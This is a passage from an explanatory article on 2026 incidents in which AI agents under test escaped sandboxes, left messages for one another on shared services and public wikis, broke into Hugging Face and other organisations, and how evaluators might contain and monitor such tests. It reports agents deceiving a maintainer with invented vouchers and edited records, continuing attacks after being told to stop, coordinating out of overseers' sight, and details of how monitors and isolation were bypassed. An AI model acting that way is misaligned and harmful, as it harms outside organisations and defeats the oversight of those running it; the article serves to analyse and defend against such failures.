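For the third, OpenAI ran "auto-review", a Codex feature in which a second model checks risky actions before they take effect, on records from the incident. OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested, but does not say how many records it tested or how often the reviewer flagged harmless actions. OpenAI also cannot tell from a replay what an agent would have done after a refusal. The July agents spent days looking for a way around a check that did not exist, and they might have tried as hard to get around a real one.

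OpenAI calls the second and third results preliminary, and METR's agreement with the company excluded safeguards. The claim is plausible for an ordinary customer, but it does not cover research models that OpenAI runs internally without these protections, or models that anyone can download and run without a filter. Detection also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about an ExploitGym run on 27 June, and the responders let the run continue.

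### Agents on a German wiki

In late August 2026, outside researchers found that AI agents had been writing to DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German-language programming wiki. They reconstructed around 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. TechSpot, a technology news site, notes that the published dataset is smaller, with 14,666 edits under 3,103 agent names. The number of names isn't a reliable count of agents, because one agent can use several.

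The agents were doing timed research on the web, usually in rounds of five questions. They had plenty of time for the first question, then a waiting period, then sometimes only about a minute for each remaining question. As far as the researchers can tell, OpenAI meant the agents to read web pages but not write to them. The agents found a way to write anyway. Many agents had the same questions, so one that had already seen a later question could help others that had not reached it.

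According to Willison, the agents made test edits on 11 May and began posting lists of links on 24 May. They made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and started making backup copies whose names began with "ZZZ". Activity stopped on 22 June and resumed briefly at the start of July.

OpenAI has acknowledged this case, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Volunteers have since found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts. Many have not been independently confirmed, and most of the new sites have not been linked to a company.

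Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers think these agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face, because they had permission to use the web and did not have to break out of a sandbox. Their task was also not a hacking test. The wiki is therefore good evidence that unauthorised communication can arise without most of the July conditions, as long as agents can leave something where others will find it and benefit from doing so.

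It is weaker evidence about other companies' models, because the agents came from the same developer as the early boards in its package service, were active in the same weeks, and may have shared some of their training. The design effect also applies to the 18,000 posts, because the agents that wrote them were reading and answering one another. The agents did misuse somebody else's website, but mainly to share answers, and nothing in the published posts amounts to a joint break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

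### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly involved another developer's model. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in late July, in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

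| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

(AISI does not give the nine directly, but both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, which leaves nine for Mythos 5.)

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project. It invented several people to vouch for the code and contacted the project's maintainers. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

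AISI warns against using the table to work out how often each model strayed, which would give about 21 per cent of runs for Mythos 5 and about 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It says that the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours rather than separate incidents, mostly a single long effort by one agent, and that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

The runs could also influence one another, because the agents communicated. One left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing accounts and material it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* (2026) reports that an agent posted the access token for a GitHub account on a public notepad, and others began to use the account. One of them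 then wrote a guide asking the rest to conserve the account's allowance of 5,000 requests an hour, add to shared files instead of overwriting them, and leave ten minutes between changes.

These rules resemble the holds and ownership claims on the July board, and agents again worked them out without being asked. AISI had not given its agents a shared package service, so they used public websites for the same purpose. But AISI describes only a few agents communicating, with no large board and no rush to join an attack. Its case shows that agents running a different developer's model can also find each other and attack outsiders, but not that several hundred of them would organise themselves.

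AISI's findings also help show which July conditions mattered. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go beyond its intended scope to solve the challenge. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But in some runs the agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly, so the task does not have to be impossible for this to happen. The legal news service Out-Law points out that the agents also had no explicit instructions about what they could not do on the internet. AISI's later simulations with GPT-6 Astra suggest that a clear rule would have helped a good deal.

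### When agents suspect a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested might behave better because it expects someone to check its conduct, or worse because it thinks the targets are fake and nobody can get hurt. Three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July show how models can differ in this respect. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration let them reach real organisations during hacking tests.

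Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how three models reacted to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached live systems and kept attacking. Claude Mythos 5 noted that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. A newer research prototype concluded that its target was real and stopped, although Anthropic says it too had already gone further than it should have.

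Herald Business reports that in AISI's test, Mythos 5 first considered that the whole internet might be simulated, then decided that GitHub was probably real and that its actions would have real consequences, and carried on. AISI says it still can't be certain when the agent understood this.

A made-up example shows how much a model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can distort a result. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of simulations and never attacks when it does, but attacks 10 per cent of the time otherwise. It will attack in 1 per cent of simulated runs and 10 per cent of live ones, so the simulation understates the live attack rate by a factor of ten. If it instead attacks 10 per cent of the time when it thinks the target is fake and never when it thinks the target is real, it will attack in 9 per cent of simulated runs. In live runs it will attack only when it mistakes a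 real target for a simulated one, as Mythos 5 did.

Experimenters usually judge what an agent believed from its written reasoning. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, objects that this text may not reflect how a model arrived at its output, and that models sometimes produce plausible reasoning unrelated to that process. His objection weakens any claim about why an agent attacked, including claims that it thought it was in a test. It doesn't affect claims about whether the agent stole a credential or posted a message, because logs record those actions directly.

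Even if an agent doesn't suspect it is in a simulation, a low attack rate there is weak evidence about live systems. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would start an attack. An experimenter who ran 300 simulations would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no attacks. If a developer then launched 20,000 agents, about 20 would start attacks, and a shared service would let the others use whatever those 20 found. Connected agents could therefore join attacks at a very high rate even if isolated agents almost never start one.

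Low rates also depend on which runs are counted. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three break-ins, or about one in 47,000. But an agent in a properly sealed sandbox could not have broken into a real company, so a useful rate would count only the runs in which the agent could reach a real target. The published figures do not include the number of such runs.

### How real attackers differ

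The attack on Hugging Face is evidence about real systems because the July agents broke into a working company with its own defences. AISI's closed test networks have no defenders who respond. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the network described earlier in three of ten attempts, which shows that it can take over a poorly defended network but doesn't show whether it can take over a guarded one. OpenAI says that the July agents also tried a variety of other attacks that failed, so we can't calculate a success rate from this success.

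The agents had very different goals from criminals or spies. They targeted Hugging Face only as a possible source of clues about their scorer. Their activity was very conspicuous, and they only simulated their destructive commands to its cloud systems. An attacker with the same access could have stolen customers' data or wrecked the service.

In *The Great Escape*, Fetterman (2026) compares the traces that OpenAI's agents left on public internet services with signs of agents in real intrusions. He expects agents in real intrusions to also store results where other agents can retrieve them, work in bursts with pauses while the model reasons, and use labels that reveal how they have divided the work. He writes that software for running attacks with AI agents, such as the ARTEX framework, now appears in real intrusions and can support several agents at once.

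But attackers mostly replace the public services with their own infrastructure, which removes some of the traces that made OpenAI's agents easy to follow. A defender who learned to look for messages on wikis and public notepads might therefore find nothing. Fetterman also works for Cisco, which sells security products and benefits when companies worry about new kinds of attack. He says early evidence suggests agent groups work well for hacking. However, the speed-up he cites, in which four agents finish in half the time at twice the cost, is a rough example and not a measurement of attacks.

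People still direct the known attacks. Anthropic reported that in September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, against about 30 organisations, with agents carrying out 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anyone could buy the product, so an AI system can be made to attack without a laboratory switching off its filters. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, likewise found that attackers got past models' safeguards without sophisticated techniques.

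OpenAI predicts that attackers will soon refine groups of agents and use them deliberately. None of these reports describes an attacker's agents recruiting one another from unrelated tasks, as the July agents did. Attackers have little need for this, because they can give every agent the same target from the start. For real attacks, the most relevant parts of the July case are probably how quickly the agents shared credentials and how they built on one another's exploits. Their spontaneous organisation is a bigger worry for developers, who run thousands of agents and do not want them to form a group.

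### A major warning or a badly built test?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, considers the incident a major warning and thinks it might be the last one this clear. In an essay giving her own views, not METR's, she compares it with cheating that developers had documented six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or read answer files they were not supposed to see. In July, over 1,000 agents worked on shared projects that outlasted individual runs, took risks for one another and tried to falsify their records. She thinks this is more than halfway from those cases to a full AI takeover that starts inside an AI company.

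In Cotra's argument, agents first set up a hidden operation on the company's own computers and disable the systems meant to detect it. They then draw in newer and more capable models, while the company hands over more of its work to them. Eventually the hidden group controls the development of later AI systems, which governments have also come to depend on. Cotra expects leading models to be capable of setting up the hidden operation by about the end of February 2027.

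"More than halfway" is her impression of how serious the behaviour was, and no scale exists to check it against. She also accepts that the July agents made little effort to hide from people, because they were trying to fool an automatic scorer. Her argument depends on the view that they could easily have tried to deceive human investigators if their task had given them a reason to.

The narrower reading is that the cases mainly show what happens when evaluators build tests badly. OpenAI gave agents tasks they could not do, removed the filters and connected the sandboxes to a service with security holes. Willison (2026) takes this view of the AISI case, writing that attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" once AISI had combined open internet access with disabled classifiers. Some commentators suspected the developers of publicising such incidents to make their products look powerful.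 The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) points out that this charge is harder to make against a government body like AISI.

Weak isolation let the agents reach outsiders, but it does not explain why they attacked, since many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope and went ahead. Faulty tasks explain more of the motive, but AISI saw agents stray even when they had what they needed to solve the task. AISI's case is also relevant to Cotra's claim about deceiving people. The Mythos 5 agent invented reviewers to mislead a real maintainer when that seemed useful for its task, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The deception was clumsy and failed, and the agent was still pursuing the goal AISI had set. No published case has shown agents trying to form a lasting, hidden group with aims of its own.

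## How can such a test be kept from harming outsiders?

OpenAI had three chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face, and each time somebody in the company had seen part of the problem. The first came around 26 May, when, according to OpenAI, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board in the package service, and agents reaching the internet without permission. The agents broke into Hugging Face more than six weeks later.

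### What the responders knew

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning OpenAI's research network for machines it could connect to. The responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service to leave each other messages and to reach other systems. The responders had now learned most of what mattered two weeks later, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. They may not have known that agents had gained administrator rights over the service the day before. OpenAI reports finding evidence of this only on 5 July, after the outage.

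OpenAI responded much more strongly to the outage. It took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had used and reported it to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. But it continued to use a service that every agent could write to, and it restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, two days after learning that agents had taken over an internal system. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at that time, or understand the significance of agents communicating. The team in May and the responders in June had both seen the board, but the information did not reach the people who most needed it.

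OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It does not explain why the on-call staff let the June run continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises its report for including none of its employees' reasoning. This makes it harder to choose a remedy, because better guidance about agents would have helped if the staff thought the board was harmless, but not if they felt unable to end an expensive run.

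OpenAI's habits probably played a part too. The company writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as a result of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Treating the incident as a behaviour problem means closing the flaw and also asking whether the same agents will look for another. OpenAI did have monitors for misaligned behaviour, but acknowledged in October that they had not been active in the July cyber evaluations.

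### Internet access left open by mistake

Three other developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into real organisations during hacking tests, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, as described earlier, and Meta reported on 5 August that one of its models had hacked a company. Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. It guessed passwords in one case and found passwords and other credentials in a public repository in the other two.

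One contractor, the security company Irregular, ran the tests in all these cases. Its spokesperson said the Meta episode involved the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. The seven victims were therefore not affected by seven independent failures. One contractor's mistake can affect several developers at once, just as one package service affected many of OpenAI's agents.

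In the Anthropic and Meta cases, the agents had internet access because someone had misconfigured the test. In July, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access and broke out of their isolation to get it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of how evaluators contain such agents, warns against treating the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as equivalent, because the environments, technical paths and consequences all differed. Neither case shows how often such incidents happen.

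The two kinds of failure also need different checks. An evaluator can find an open connection by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before the test begins. OpenAI's sandbox would probably have passed this check in July, because its direct connection was closed. To find a weakness in a supporting service, someone has to attack it, ideally with a model at least as capable as the one being tested.

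Accurate instructions might have prevented some of the harm in Anthropic's tests, because Anthropic had wrongly told its models that they were offline. Such instructions would probably have prevented little of the harm in OpenAI's tests, because many of the July agents knew that Hugging Face was out of scope.

### Separate services and simulated targets

Evaluators can give every run its own package service and credentials. This removes the shared store that the July agents used as a message board. It also stops one run from inheriting another's discoveries, which happened on 19 July. OpenAI went further and removed Artifactory from its research containers.

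Separate services take storage and setup time, which add up quickly with tens of thousands of agents. A fixed copy of the packages that every agent can read and none can change takes less of both. But it will lack whatever its designers forgot to include, and missing files led agents to leave notes in May. An offline test therefore needs more work beforehand to confirm that agents can do the tasks with what they have. Full separation also makes it impossible to study groups of agents. An experimenter who wants to study them can give each planned group its own service, sealed off from all the others.

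Isolation may still be incomplete. OpenAI has set its strongest models to attack its new research environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found, among other things, ways to communicate across isolated tasks, escapes from hardened virtual machines, and new routes to the internet.

If the targets are simulated, an agent that does only its assigned task harms nobody, though the test is less realistic, as described earlier. Simulated targets cannot protect outsiders from an agent that leaves its task, and the assigned targets in July were simulated too. A decoy like OpenAI's honeypot gives some protection against agents that stray, because an attack on the decoy can set off an alarm while the agent is still inside the test. OpenAI is adding such tripwires to its research systems.

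### Network limits that fail separately

In July, the service that supplied software was also the agents' main route to the internet, so one weakness opened both. Network limits help most when they do not depend on the service or on one another. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two barriers has a 2 per cent chance of containing a hole that the agents will find. If the holes are unrelated, both barriers fail in 0.04 per cent of tests. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that a single stolen credential opens both, the risk rises to about 1 per cent, roughly 26 times as high, although neither barrier is much weaker on its own. A second barrier therefore adds little if the same administrator account controls both.

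On 19 July, agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The secrets included credentials for sensors belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI now requires two independent sets of network limits for high-risk workloads, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster of machines. It also tries to prevent workloads from changing their own limits.

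Without the live web, agents can't look up documentation or known bugs as a real attacker would, so the test may underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, nevertheless concludes that the company should train its most advanced models with no live internet access. Models with live access can also harm outsiders during tasks other than hacking tests. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while it was making up and carrying out example tasks on random web pages.

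### Monitoring across runs

A monitor that reads one run at a time can miss what a group of agents is doing, so an evaluator also needs one that looks at shared services and network traffic across all the runs. The July board received roughly 70,000 messages and files over several days, or about 59 for each agent that used it. That number is easy to overlook or dismiss in a transcript of millions of tokens, but the shared service's records showed a very large surge.

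*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the monitoring that OpenAI expanded after the incident. Lightweight detectors first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. Suspicious cases go to a second model that reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and then to an investigating agent that can read the monitored agent's whole history. For sensitive workloads, a fourth stage compares the transcript with network logs. Since the first detectors may miss unfamiliar misbehaviour, OpenAI also sends a random 5 per cent of the traffic they did not flag to the second stage. Most of this monitoring still examines one agent's record at a time, although OpenAI plans to treat unauthorised coordination between runs as a reason to escalate.

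When OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity through its new monitors, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after agents escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has published a check of this result, and it is unclear which escape OpenAI means. Agents first reached an outside site at 00:06 on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first obtained confidential files from Hugging Face's systems. An alert 30 hours before that point would fall late on 9 July, the night on which OpenAI says an agent that had taken control of its virtual machine got onto the internet. If OpenAI means that escape, the alert would have come nearly two days after the first outside contact, but still early enough to protect Hugging Face if somebody had acted on it.

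OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra computation needed for monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the computation being monitored, with large differences between workloads. An evaluator on a fixed budget will therefore run fewer agents, but monitoring does not make the test less realistic, provided the agents can't tell that a monitor is reading their work.

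### Who stops the test, and when

The alert worked and the responders understood much of what it meant, so a better monitor would not have changed the decision of 27 June. They treated stopping as the step that needed a justification. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects the teams it contacts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

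Under this rule, false alarms can take up staff time and ruin results. If 20,000 agents are running and half a per cent set off a false alarm, staff have 100 alerts to clear. In a group test, pausing one agent changes what the others can read and do, so the experimenter may have to discard the whole group's results. That loss is large because a connected group counts as little more than one observation, and the prospect of it gives researchers a reason to argue for letting a run continue.

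Telling the agent to stop isn't a reliable safeguard. In a UK AI Security Institute test, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real project. Anthropic reviewed the test and reported on 23 October that it was "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". The model persisted even when Anthropic told it that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real developers.

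The evaluator needs an off switch that works without the agent's cooperation, and a list of everything that is running. In July, OpenAI's list was incomplete. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the internal research model's family, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. OpenAI's *Control Room*, introduced on 9 November, is meant to solve both problems. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each research job gets its own identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with a central service whether that job may continue. Once someone cancels the job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If the central service fails, all requests stop.

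On the attack's busiest day, the agents took one recorded action about every 11 seconds. At that pace, they could take about three more during a 35-second shutdown. The human response takes much longer. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and the responders then have another 30 minutes to decide. The agents could take about 320 actions in that hour. A switch also cannot remove programs that agents have already left on someone else's machines. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent performance tests, or said how often it has used the system or how many of those stops were false alarms.

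Someone also has to be responsible for deciding whether to pause a test. In June and July, different people knew about the board, responded to alerts and were responsible for restarting the tests. Siddik recommends that evaluators settle before a test who can pause it, who escalates a problem and who notifies outsiders. In its plan, OpenAI promises to clarify who can make these decisions, but it refers to teams rather than one named person. Naming one person would make a test almost no less realistic, though that person has to be reachable at all hours and should have no stake in the test finishing on time. The same person could be responsible for notifying outsiders, which has often been slow. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal on 18 June. Australia's prime minister made this public on 24 September and complained that the company had taken too long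 to reveal it.

### What the developers paused and resumed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and suspended other research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It resumed these runs one workload at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments. OpenAI was still blocking ExploitGym internally when it published its technical report on 26 August, but by 1 September it had used the hardest ExploitGym tasks in the simulated honeypot test.

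The new arrangements were soon tested on 20 September, when a model in training used a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Detection was much faster than in the summer, but containment had failed again, two months after OpenAI began rebuilding it. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

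OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run. A full safety case, as used in aviation, uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for AI, but the company already requires an approved safety case of some kind for every research job that involves agents.

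Anthropic has said more about changes to its models than about changes to its test environments. It says its newer models are less likely to take destructive actions like those of Mythos 5, and that it is adjusting its training after the false police tip. It also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, but says it made that decision independently of any security incidents, so the delay isn't evidence of a change in testing.

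These pauses were voluntary, and OpenAI says its own put it at a competitive disadvantage, with no assurance that other laboratories apply comparable standards. In a proposal reported on 1 December, its leaders suggested common rules that would require developers to show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. The leaders did not specify who would enforce the rules.

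### Investigations from outside

METR proposed a different remedy soon after OpenAI admitted its role. It wants developers to log every serious case of agents acting against their users' intentions, and outside researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. In May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, METR had published a report documenting 44 incidents at several companies.

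According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks an independent root-cause investigation should establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The investigators would need to run the models themselves, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also retrain models without parts of that data to see what changes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter first inquiries to get basic facts out quickly. Its own investigation of the July attack was closer to these shorter inquiries.

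In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may receive unreleased models, source code, training data and access to staff, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will test whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. This is far more access than METR had in August, and it would let outsiders check claims such as the replay result. But the work covers current models and safeguards, and the announcement doesn't commit OpenAI to a full inquiry into what happened in July.

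OpenAI still chooses whom to admit and on what terms, but courts and prosecutors can act without its permission. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. California sued it in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Lawyers could obtain the internal messages that would explain the decision of 27 June. However, lawsuits are designed to establish liability, and a company that expects to be sued has good reason to keep fewer written records.
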